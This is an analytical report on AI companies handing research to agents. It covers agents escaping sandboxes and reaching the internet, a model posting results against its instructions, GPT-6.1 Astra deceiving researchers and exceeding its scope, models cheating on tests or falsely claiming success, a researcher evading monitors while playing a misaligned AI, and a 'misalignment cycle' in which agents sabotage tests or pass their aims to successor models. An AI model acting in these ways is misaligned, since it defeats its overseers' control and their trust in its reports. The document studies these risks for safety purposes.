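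Jaffe and Sherburn express taste as a multiple of computing power. If the expert needs 40 hours to reach a score and a model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier of the 20 models, at 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), which is equivalent to matching the expert's 40-hour result in about 17 hours. This is a strong result because the model's average attempt was compared with the best human attempt. Claude Fable 5.1 had a multiplier of about 1.7, but its interval extends below 1, so it may be no better than the experts.

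If letting agents choose experiments helped an AI company as much as it did in the test, the benefit would equal having 2.3 times as many chips. Under Greenblatt's rough rule, progress would then be about 1.5 times as fast. The actual gain could be quite different, because the test uses one chip and runs one experiment at a time, while companies run many large experiments at once.

The multiplier has doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Putting the new trend into a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project raises from 51% to 88% the probability that better choices of experiments alone could keep progress accelerating. Jaffe and Sherburn call this a naive extrapolation, not a forecast. The quality of the final solutions has doubled only about every 15 months, with no sign of acceleration, so the recent acceleration is in how quickly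 models reach good solutions.

Few of those solutions are original. An AI labeler compared 540 of the models' submissions with the published literature. Most followed a known recipe or combined known methods, and some changed a known method. None contained a newly invented component, and neither did about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful attempts. This shows that a model can beat experts on these problems without a new idea. It doesn't show that people are more original, because the human experts didn't invent anything in their 40 hours either.

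Models were worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from luck. The strongest experts began by measuring how much the score varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. This does limited harm over 40 hours, but an agent running a research program for months could build many experiments on a result that was due only to chance.

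### Who defines success

The models could check their progress against a score, but real research often has no such score. Jaffe and Sherburn repeated four of the problems without telling the models how their solutions would be scored. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four problems, the drop could be due to chance, and the comparison was unfair to the model because the experts it was measured against had been able to see their scores. Still, the result suggests that much of the models' apparent taste depends on someone else defining success.

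People also defined success in Anthropic's project on weak models supervising strong ones, where their only meaningful role was to set the direction. They wrote the scoring rubric, and the agents proposed the ideas and ran the experiments, according to Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*.

The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the project's nine copies of Claude repeatedly tried to game the evaluation instead of solving the problem. Somebody had to decide that those attempts didn't count. Anthropic accepts that the task was unusually well suited to automation and that most alignment problems are much harder to define and measure.

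"Direction-setting" is broad here because it includes writing the rubric, which guided the agents thousands of times without anyone having to be present. A researcher who wrote a good rubric could direct months of work in a few days. If the rubric was poor, the agents would put the same effort into the wrong target, and would probably reach it faster than people would.

Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents two research questions that had no automatic score. The questions came from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, so the agents couldn't have seen the answers in training or found them online. The agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering and wrote up their results. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. Another attempt at one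 of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same result.

Two papers are a very small sample, and NeurIPS rejects most of the papers people submit. The original authors know the questions better than anyone, but they may also favor their own approach. Anthropic has released stronger models since the study. Even so, the agents failed at something the scored tests don't measure. They could complete every step of producing a paper, but they couldn't produce one that an expert in the field would accept. The study also found that the agents sometimes violated their instructions.

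### Choosing the problem

People chose the questions in all of these tests. Measuring how well AI systems choose research questions themselves is harder, because the right answer may not be known for years.

*Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) tests research taste without assuming that there is a right answer. The researchers show a model the goal and main results of a recent paper and ask it to choose between two next steps, one recommended by the paper's authors and one from a similar paper. They record whether the model agrees with the authors, consistently disagrees or gives unstable answers. Consistent disagreement might be a sign of bad taste or of a good idea that the authors missed. Instability is more clearly a problem, since a model whose choice depends on the order of the options has no real preference.

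*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares models with whole research communities instead. AI agents read the literature in four areas, including world models and automated research, and wrote more than 90,000 research proposals. Their choices fell well short of those made by human researchers in the same areas. The agents were better at finding the directions people were pursuing than at turning those directions into concrete approaches.

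An AI system with better taste than the whole field would also do badly in this comparison, since it would propose things that nobody else was working on. To check for this, experts judged AI proposals and human papers from 2026 without knowing which were which. The AI proposals that resembled no human paper were rated worst. This suggests that they were weak ideas rather than missed opportunities, though the experts may share their field's blind spots.

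These results seem to conflict with TasteVal, where the best model chose concrete experiments better than the experts did. The likely reason is that a model in TasteVal can try a mediocre idea, see the score and try something else, dozens of times if the experiments are short. A model writing a proposal has to judge in advance whether the idea will work. Models are also getting better at predicting results. In another part of TasteVal, they had to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from a description of each experiment and the results of earlier ones. The best models have closed about half the gap between repeating the last score and the most accurate prediction possible. If the trend continues, they will have closed 90% of it by about 2030.

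Agents' mistakes also cost little. An attempt by Opus 5.5 in TasteVal cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, so a company could buy 32 AI attempts for the price of one expert attempt. If a score shows which attempt is best, the company can keep that one; otherwise, a person or an AI system has to compare all 32 results.

A company could respond to this evidence by letting agents choose experiments wherever a score is available and having people choose the problems. But agents can gain real authority over problems too. If a research director asks an agent to write up the best five of a hundred ideas and then picks one, she has formally set the direction, but the agent has rejected 95 ideas she never considered. She also has to compare the proposals before anyone has tested them. In *IdeaTaste*, AI proposals came closest to human papers in presentation and fell furthest behind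 in their expected chance of success, so a weak proposal may still look good.

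## What pushes companies to widen AI authority and what makes them withdraw it

A research director who suspects that her agents' proposals look better than they are can stop and check them herself. Checking delays her company's work, and the delays have been getting longer.

### What a human step costs

Pistillo and colleagues point out that a company forgoes more by keeping a human step as agents speed up everything around it. The loss also grows with the number of agents waiting on the same person. If one approval used to hold up a single agent and now holds up a hundred, an hour's delay wastes up to a hundred times as much agent work, even though the approval is only as useful as before.

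The pressure to widen AI authority is strongest on small checks that interrupt agents all day. A committee that approves a handful of model releases a year delays agents very little by comparison. That may be part of why AI systems took over most transcript review early, while senior staff still authorize releases.

Automated checks also take computing power. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company's expanded monitoring needs roughly 20% as much as the monitored models use. With a fixed number of chips, that leaves about a sixth less for the models than they would have without monitoring. A company can recover some of it by making the monitor less thorough.

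Users also push for looser safeguards. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes new safeguards for a model that works alone for long periods. The company deliberately made the first version cautious and has since adjusted it to interrupt people less. OpenAI says this hasn't weakened the safeguards, and a monitor that keeps raising false alarms does need fixing. But users complain only about needless interruptions, because they notice every one, while a missed alarm may go unnoticed for months.

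### What a lead is worth

Delay hurts a company more if a rival is making progress in the meantime. Anthropic's *2028: Two Scenarios for Global AI Leadership* (May 2026), quoted by Pistillo and colleagues, predicts that once the most capable models help build their successors, an early advantage could compound "into a durable lead in AI itself". The title suggests that Anthropic was thinking at least partly of countries, but the same reasoning applies to companies.

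A company that expects AI research to speed up has a strong reason not to spend a month on approvals, because a month's delay would then leave its models further behind than it does now. Suppose two companies improve at the same pace, one a month behind the other, and some measure of their models' ability doubles every four months. The leader's models are then about 19% better on that measure. If AI research speeds up until the measure doubles every month, the same one-month gap makes the leader's models twice as good.

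For the lead to last, though, the follower must also be unable to copy the leader's methods. In one small case, OpenAI's long-running model was working on a public contest to train a little language model in as few steps as possible. It found a better method and posted it on the contest's public page, although its instructions were to report only inside the company. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but six later record-setting entries cited it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Companies presumably guard their main training methods better than this, so the case shows only that a good idea can reach competitors fast once it gets out.

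Rivalry has also changed what Anthropic promises. In February 2026, the company rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Two closely matched companies would both lack such a lead, so under a rule like this neither would have to stop. One argument for the change is that a careful company that stops alone may leave the field to less careful ones, but any company that considers itself careful can make the same argument.

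Ordinary business competition also pushes companies to widen AI authority. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic as competing fiercely for business customers. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, days before Anthropic's stock market debut, and said it beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of multistep professional work at a fraction of the cost. Customers will pay for a model that can finish a long job without help, and a company that builds one can use it in its own research.

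Rivalry hasn't forced every company to advertise autonomy. The Los Angeles Times reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, wrote in 2025 that he wanted AI "within limits" and without a high degree of autonomy, though his statement is weak evidence about what Microsoft's agents are allowed to do.

### Targets with dates

By early 2026, automated AI research was an "explicit and public milestone" at every leading American lab, according to Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*. OpenAI had the most specific plan, with automated research "interns" within about nine months and a fully automated research workforce in about two years.

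OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had met its target of building an AI "intern", a system that works under human direction and can handle well-specified assignments, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. Its next target is an automated researcher by March 2028. Elon Musk said in March 2026 that xAI might fully automate the improvement of its models by the end of that year, and would do so no later than 2027.

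These targets mostly describe what a system should be able to do. OpenAI could have a system capable of running a research program in March 2028 and still require a person to approve each experiment. Pistillo and colleagues therefore go beyond what OpenAI has announced when they conclude that companies expect to complete handoff in 2027 or 2028.

A company that sets a target for what its AI can do tends to give the AI more authority as well. The only convincing way to show that an agent can run a research program is to let it run one, and the managers responsible for the target need that evidence before the deadline. They will probably start with a small program on a limited budget. If it goes well, the obvious next experiment is to give the agent a larger program.

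OpenAI wrote in September that rapid self-improvement isn't necessarily something to pursue, and that whether to proceed must depend on preserving human control and on democratic choices. It also admitted that it doesn't yet know how to get "all the way to aligned, full RSI" safely (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors). The March 2028 deadline is a clear date, but whether OpenAI can still preserve human control is a judgment its own staff will have to make as that date approaches.

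### Trust that builds with use

A company can also widen an agent's authority without anyone deciding to, as people get used to working with it. By default, Claude Code asks for permission before each action, but users can approve everything automatically. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions, and that the share rose to more than 40% by 750 sessions.

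Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns (a turn is one continuous stretch of the agent's work), while more experienced users did so in about 9%. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners check each step beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, whereas experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, however, concludes that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

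Anthropic's explanation is plausible, but the interruptions are poor evidence that users were watching for danger. When Claude classified the reasons for them, it found that users were supplying missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, and that the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. Other common reasons were that users had enough help to continue alone, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. Users who interrupt for these reasons are trying to get the task done, and may not notice a risky action that does it well.

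The study has other limits. Part of the rise in automatic approval may just reflect people changing a default setting that annoyed them. The figures cover only users who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published the study five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that heavily probably trusted it more to begin with.

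Some of the growth in autonomy seems to come from habit. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest turns (the top one in a thousand) went from under 25 minutes to over 45. The rise was smooth, whereas better models alone should have made the length jump with each release. The length fell somewhat after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling. The median turn stayed at about 45 seconds throughout, so most people were still giving the agent very short jobs.

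People were also less involved in harder work. Among customers who connect to Claude through their own software, a person was involved in 87% of the agent's actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Approving every step of a long task is impractical, and experienced users may take on more of the complex tasks. Claude partly makes up for this by asking questions more than twice as often on the hardest tasks as on the simplest, though Anthropic cautions that it may not ask at the right moments.

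Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. It cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person nearly five hours. At that success rate, someone still has to check the work for failures. Anthropic also warns that the estimate isn't directly comparable with its own measurement of the autonomy people give models. But a manager who believes in the overhang will see supervision as holding the model back.

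Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that users approve 93% of AI agents' permission requests. Switching to automatic approval would therefore change the outcome of only 7% of requests, and a user who has approved a few thousand can reasonably feel that reviewing them is pointless. Whether it is depends on what the agents would have done if the other 7% had been approved.

### What a clean record leaves out

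Trust based on experience is often sensible. An agent that has fixed hundreds of small bugs without trouble will probably fix the next one too. But it is a mistake to extend the same trust to much larger jobs, where failures that were too rare to notice in small ones can become likely.

Suppose an agent does something seriously wrong once in every 100,000 actions, at random. A small job takes 20 actions, so about one in 5,000 goes wrong. Someone who gives the agent 750 such jobs has an 86% chance of never seeing a failure. If that person then gives the agent a project that takes 50,000 actions, the chance of at least one failure is 39%, even though the agent is as reliable per action as before.

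The record in this example could not have ruled the problem out. After n jobs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n (with 95% confidence), so 750 clean jobs are compatible with one failure in 250. A company can lower this limit by pooling the records of thousands of users. A million clean jobs would bring it down to about three in a million, as long as future jobs resemble past ones.

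OpenAI found that its earlier models usually gave up and returned to the user when they hit a restriction, while its long-running model often kept trying and looked for ways around it. Each step could look acceptable to an approval system even when nobody would have approved the result of the whole sequence. Short sessions would not have revealed this behavior, however many were run, because they end before the agent has had time to persist.

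Companies also learn little from small jobs about how much damage a failure could do. In Anthropic's sample of almost a million agent actions, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A record of almost entirely reversible actions is a weak basis for letting an agent start a three-month training run.

The agent with the good record may not be the one that gets the larger job, because companies replace their models every few months and users' trust carries over to a successor that has no record of its own. A record also looks better than it should if the checks behind it miss problems. In October 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, reported on a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems in which they had found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored (The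 Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026).

### Access withdrawn from a long-running model

OpenAI's long-running model is also the clearest case of a company taking authority back from an agent already in use. Earlier in 2026, the model had disproved a well-known conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and OpenAI had given a limited group inside the company access to it. It then repeatedly acted outside its restrictions in ways that standard pre-deployment tests had not revealed, so OpenAI paused all internal access.

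The company then turned the failures into new tests. It found that its models got worse at remembering instructions as a session went on, and trained them to remember instructions for longer. It also added a monitor that follows the whole session instead of judging one action at a time. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user, who may let the work continue if the alarm was false.

Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company rated the ones they missed as low in severity. In one of those, the model tried to shut down every process it was allowed to stop on the machine it was using, and failed only because the command timed out. That rating seems to reflect the outcome as much as what the model tried to do.

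OpenAI doesn't say how long the pause lasted. By July 20, when it published its account, limited access had been back for several weeks without any serious circumvention of the safeguards. That record is short and covers only one model in one kind of use.

### After the break-in at Hugging Face

The same month, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that they also got into four other services, which OpenAI didn't name. The company immediately stopped running its most capable models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It allowed code execution again fairly quickly under tighter restrictions, then decided for each kind of work whether that work could resume.

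OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company restricted Astra, a model then still in development, in early August because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level in its safety policy. A model at this level can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI required work with Astra to move to more secure environments and gave priority to safety and alignment research. A significant number of projects were still waiting on August 18. By September 1, the company had concluded that Astra met the description of a "critical" model. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that this may have been the first time a leading company publicly slowed a model specifically over cyber concerns.

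OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. During the pause, engineers strengthened the research environments, tested them against attack and extended the monitoring. The company held back its largest planned run for longer, until August 28 according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), while it continued smaller runs to gather more evidence that the model behaved as intended. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September.

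Anthropic also withdrew some authority that summer. At the end of July, it disclosed that its models had breached three outside organizations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests. It halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

### Eleven days in September

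On September 20, an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. A person began reviewing the alarm within minutes, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. In response, OpenAI paused the training and internal use of its most capable models.

The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. In that time, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments. They succeeded in several ways, partly through previously unknown flaws in widely used software. OpenAI fixed the flaws, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and restarted training on October 1 without internet access.

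OpenAI's standard for restarting was fairly modest. It reported finding no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity" from the monitors. There might still be routes that are difficult to use, or that agents could use only while being seen. OpenAI had needed two and a half hours to stop an agent it could see, so the safety of restarting depends heavily on how much the shutdown system has improved. METR and Redwood had not verified OpenAI's repairs of the weaknesses they had found.

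### The model that stayed on the shelf

OpenAI was still in this pause when news came out that it had cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Moon (2026) reports in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* that the model hadn't met OpenAI's safety standards. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, adds that in internal tests it had ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. People had expected the model to be a major improvement, especially at handling tasks without human help.

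OpenAI described the problem more mildly, saying the model wasn't as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what kind of work it had done. Both failings matter more as authority grows, because a person who approves only a goal depends on the agent to stay within it and learns what happened mainly from the agent's report.

GPT-6 Astra had been released only weeks earlier, and OpenAI's safety report found it better at staying within its authorized scope. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol, another OpenAI model. The company acknowledged that models can sometimes tell when they are being tested, which limits what can be concluded from such results. Even if the results were entirely accurate, the next version of Astra did not reliably behave as well.

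Bloomberg reports that OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 to establish stronger safeguards. OpenAI never restored that release, but it released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, about seven weeks after the cancellation became public. The cancellation prevented customers from delegating work to GPT-6.1, but a company can use a model internally without releasing it, as OpenAI did with the model that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem.

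### Whether delegation moves only one way

These cases rule out the simplest version of the claim that companies can only give agents more authority. In the roughly eleven weeks between the break-in at Hugging Face and October 1, OpenAI stopped some of its most important training for a total of 25 days. OpenAI said in August that its new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. It accepted those setbacks, and then a second pause, while racing Anthropic.

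But OpenAI took back only permissions, such as internet access, the use of certain tools and the right to keep running. None of the accounts describes people taking back a function, for example by writing the code themselves again or reading the transcripts that AI monitors used to read. Permissions are much easier to withdraw. An engineer can cut off internet access in minutes, but a company whose agents put in several workdays for every human workday doesn't have the staff to take over that work.

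After agents broke out of their restrictions, OpenAI's repairs included relying more on other agents to contain them. Its new monitoring passes suspicious activity to a series of increasingly powerful automated investigators, and agents tested the defenses in September. The company expects models to do most of its security work soon, "including defending against other models". It considers this crucial because the safeguards would then grow stronger as the models do, and it may well be right.

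The volume of work didn't fall for long, if it fell at all. Despite the September pause, OpenAI's agents did nearly twice as much work per human workday in November as in mid-August. This doesn't show that they had more authority, since they could have been doing more work with narrower permissions. The loss of internet access during training suggests that this was partly true.

A longer pause would be harder for one company to take alone, and people in the industry have started asking for a joint one. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed an open statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination within the industry and global cooperation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed. Musk also agreed, six months after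 setting his target of full automation by 2027.

Anthropic has said it would slow down or pause if its global competitors verifiably did the same. This offer covers the case its February policy leaves out, in which no company has a large lead. But the competitors would have to agree, and each would need a way to confirm that the others had stopped. Confirming this could be hard. After its September pause, OpenAI restarted training on October 1 but didn't announce it until October 23, so for three weeks its competitors had no public statement that the pause was over.

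## How delegated research can pass on errors and misaligned aims

A company can stop an agent in minutes, but that doesn't undo the work it has already done. If the agent generated training data for the next model, or graded that model's answers, the next model may have picked up a flaw that remains after the agent is stopped. That model could then pass the flaw on to the successor it helps build.

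### The misalignment cycle

Pistillo and colleagues call the most dangerous version of this a "misalignment cycle". A company unknowingly gives a misaligned agent a role in training or testing the next model. The agent uses that role to give its successor the same aims, or to sabotage the tests that would have exposed those aims. The successor is more capable, so the company trusts it with more of the research, which puts it in a better position to do the same with the next model.

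This requires several things to go wrong in a row. Apollo Research's *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (2026) assumes that the company uses a highly capable system for AI research and that the system is inclined to scheme, or covertly pursue aims its developers didn't intend. It doesn't assume that the system does everything perfectly or can escape detection.

| Step | What must hold | Where the chain can break |
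|---|---|---|
| A misaligned agent gets research work | Earlier tests didn't reveal its aims | Tests or monitors expose it |
| It influences the next model's training | It can alter data, reward signals or training code, and tries to | It lacks access, or a reviewer rejects the change |
| The successor acquires the same aims | The change has the intended effect and survives later training | The attempt misfires, or later training removes the effect |
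| The company doesn't notice | The agent distorts the tests, or the successor hides its aims | Testers who don't rely on the agent find the problem |
| The successor repeats the process | It gets at least as much authority and also tries to pass on its aims | The company limits its role, or it never tries |

Testing may be one of the weaker barriers to passing on misaligned aims. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from ones deliberately trained to be misaligned, such as "Hacker-Opus". Models can also recognize tests without saying so. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos Preview mentioned being tested in about 1% of transcripts, while its internal activity showed signs of this awareness in 29%. When researchers suppressed that activity, the model misbehaved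 modestly more often.

The hardest step for the agent is probably giving its successor a particular aim. Its developers don't know how to do this reliably, and the agent would have much the same problem. It could easily do bad alignment research, but the resulting successor might have aims that match neither the developers' nor the agent's, and so have no reason to continue the agent's project. The successor would still be misaligned, but it might not cooperate with the other models or hide their behavior.

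An agent can also pass on a trait without trying to. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes how researchers give a "teacher" model a trait, such as a love of cats, and ask it to do something unrelated, such as continue sequences of numbers. They then train a "student" model on the answers. The student may come to love cats too, although its training data contained only numbers. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that learned skills and backdoors (hidden behaviors that a particular input triggers) can spread in the same way.

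The effect is most consistent when both models derive from the same model. *Beyond Owls* describes earlier work in which a preference for owls didn't pass between models with different origins, such as from GPT-4.1 to one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Training each generation from scratch might therefore prevent this kind of transfer, but the new model could still learn a flaw from data that openly displays it.

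### Agents that nobody approved

A misaligned agent might act without a company giving it a role. In May 2026, METR published an assessment of whether agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could set up their own operations. METR had access to the companies' most capable internal models and some confidential information. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the main finding was that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission.

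METR thought the agents could not have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation, or kept one running if the company made shutting it down a high priority. The agents were good at engineering tasks whose results are easy to verify, but much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent. They routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish hard tasks or appear to have finished them. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

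To test the monitoring, a METR researcher worked inside Anthropic for several weeks and played a misaligned AI. The researcher disabled or evaded the monitors with modest effort, but would have been caught almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that models at the time would find it very hard to do the same, because they needed to write out their reasoning to do hard tasks.

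In an assessment made before the break-in at Hugging Face, METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. Even a small rogue deployment could start a misalignment cycle if it gained access to the training data, because altering data takes far less computing power than training a model.

### A small risk over ten generations

Suppose each new generation of models has a 2% chance of a serious undetected flaw. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one of ten generations is flawed is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%.

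Each generation's chance of having a flaw is unlikely to be independent of the others', because the same company builds them all with many of the same tools, tests and assumptions. In the extreme case, a single blind spot affects either all ten generations or none. The chance of any flaw is then only 2%, but if there is one, the company has no sound model to use for comparison.

Generations can also inherit flaws. Suppose a sound generation has a 2% chance of producing a flawed one, but a flawed generation has a 90% chance of producing another flawed one. The chance of at least one flawed generation in ten is still 18%, but the chance that the tenth is flawed rises from 2% without inheritance to 12% with it.

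The risk could also grow as models become harder to test. If it rose by one percentage point per generation, from 2% for the first to 11% for the tenth, the chance of at least one flaw across all ten would be about 49%.

### Whether a flaw grows or shrinks

Many flaws vary in size. A model might cut corners on one task in a thousand, and its successor might do so more or less often. In a simple model of this, each generation multiplies the size of the flaw by k:

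size after n generations = original size × kⁿ

Over ten generations, the flaw shrinks to about a tenth of its original size if k is 0.8, stays the same if k is 1, and grows to about six times its original size if k is 1.2.

Training and testing lower k by removing part of the flaw, while greater capability and authority raise it by making the remainder more harmful. Suppose a company removes 60% of a flaw in each generation, but what is left does twice as much damage as it would have in the previous generation. Then k is 0.4 × 2, or 0.8. If the company removes only 40%, k is 1.2. A moderate decline in the quality of testing could therefore make the harm grow with each generation instead of shrinking.

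Even when k is below 1, flaws persist if each generation introduces new ones. If every generation adds a flaw of size 1, the total settles at 1/(1 − k), which is 5 when k is 0.8 and 20 when k is 0.95.

k can also change over time. Suppose it is 0.8 for five generations and 1.3 for the next five, perhaps because agents have taken over the testing. After nine generations, the flaw is still slightly smaller than in the original model. After ten, it is 22% larger and growing by 30% per generation. A company that only compared each model with the original would see no problem until the tenth generation, although the flaw had been growing since the sixth.

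### What evidence bears on k

Nobody has measured k for successive models at an AI company, and misalignment has no agreed unit. The closest experiments point in different directions.

*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) found that models that started out safe became less safe over repeated rounds of training on their own safe answers. The researchers have only an initial hypothesis about the cause. They tested two families of models with up to 32 billion parameters, and it is still unknown whether training meant to make a model more capable has the same effect. The result also doesn't prove that k is above 1, because small new flaws introduced in each round would also add up if nothing removed them.

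However, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) found that AI systems doing research could reduce ten known alignment problems. Public benchmarks or automated tools could measure each one, so progress was easy to recognize. The study didn't test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks, and the methods may have harmed abilities that it didn't measure.

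*SAHOO* (2026) tries to control the drift directly. It tracks changes in the meaning, wording, structure and distribution of a model's outputs, and blocks improvements that would violate set constraints. On three types of benchmark tasks, the models improved while their alignment stayed stable. *SAHOO* leaves to future work whether the drift detector would work against an adversary, which matters a great deal if the model is trying to hide something.

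Results are also mixed for ordinary product releases. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compared eight models from four families. From one generation to the next, attempts to elicit harmful answers succeeded 8% more often with OpenAI's GPT models and 10% more often with Claude, but 7% less often with Mistral's Pixtral and 5% less often with Qwen. Claude was still the least harmful family and Pixtral the most. The GPT models got worse at handling requests that included images, but slightly better with text alone. These changes came from ordinary development, so they are weak evidence about models that AI systems build.

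Hoping that AI systems will improve their successors' alignment amounts to hoping that k will stay below 1. The evidence makes this plausible for flaws that somebody knows how to measure. There is little reason to assume it for flaws without a test, because nobody is deliberately training them away.

### Honest mistakes in research that is hard to check

The arithmetic is the same whether a flaw comes from sabotage or from an honest mistake, but the defenses differ. A saboteur puts the flaw where reviewers are unlikely to look, and may move it if the reviewers change their methods. An agent that made an honest mistake isn't hiding anything and might help find it, but monitoring for deception won't catch the mistake.

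Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that honest mistakes alone could lead to catastrophe. They consider a plan in which copies of one agent, together with people, assess whether the next agent is scheming. If the assessment is favorable, the next agent goes to work and helps assess its own successor. They assume that the first agent isn't scheming and that nobody sabotages the research, but the plan could still produce a convincing assessment that is wrong.

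Some research tasks have clear standards of success, such as proving a theorem or writing code for an experiment. Others require judgment, and people's judgment on some of these is systematically unreliable. Alignment research has many tasks of this kind because researchers can't safely give a powerful model a real opportunity to cause serious harm and see what it does. They rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and judge what the results imply. Capabilities research is easier to check because a company can usually train a model, test it and see whether it improved.

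Bowkis and colleagues expect mistakes by AI systems that do research to be harder to catch than mistakes by people. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes people notice. AI systems may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might put the word "scheming" in the name of a test file and so alert the model being tested. Eventually, the research may rest on arguments that people can't follow.

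Current models sometimes cheat or lie under pressure to succeed. When Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.7 impossible coding tasks, it tried to cheat on the tests 45% of the time. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such tasks in 29% of samples. These cases are closer to dishonesty than to honest error, and people can still catch many of them, but agents may face the same kind of pressure in research that is much harder to check.

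Combining results is another source of error. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a new agent is scheming, and ten papers each halve the odds. If the papers are independent, the chance falls to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, which would make the papers worthless. The chance of scheming is then about 5%, roughly fifty times as high, even if every experiment was done carefully.

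Human researchers share assumptions too, and Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that human research also contains undetected errors. They argue that AI research would be worse, but they rely mainly on plausible reasons rather than a measured comparison. One of their proposed experiments could provide some evidence. One team would have an agent hide errors in a collection of papers, and another team would try to find them with AI help.

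### More research than people can read

Even mistakes that a careful reader would catch can survive if nobody has time to read the work. Lermen estimates that 10,000 agents, each producing about 1,000 tokens per second, would write roughly a trillion tokens a day. A thousand people reading full time would get through about 100 million words a day, so the agents would write about 10,000 times as much as the people could read. If the number of agents grew as fast as the world's AI computing capacity, the ratio would reach about a million after four years.

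The starting rate is probably too high. At that rate, 10,000 agents would have written the 130 billion tokens of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort in under four hours, but the effort took 88 hours. Even if the rate is twenty times too high, the agents would still write several hundred times as much as a thousand people could read.

People can read summaries instead of every token, just as a research director doesn't have to read every line of code. But at Lermen's ratio, a summary could keep only one word in every 10,000, and an AI system would choose what to keep. Repeated false alarms can make people as careless as a run of good results does, and even when an alarm is real, people still have to work out how to fix the model.

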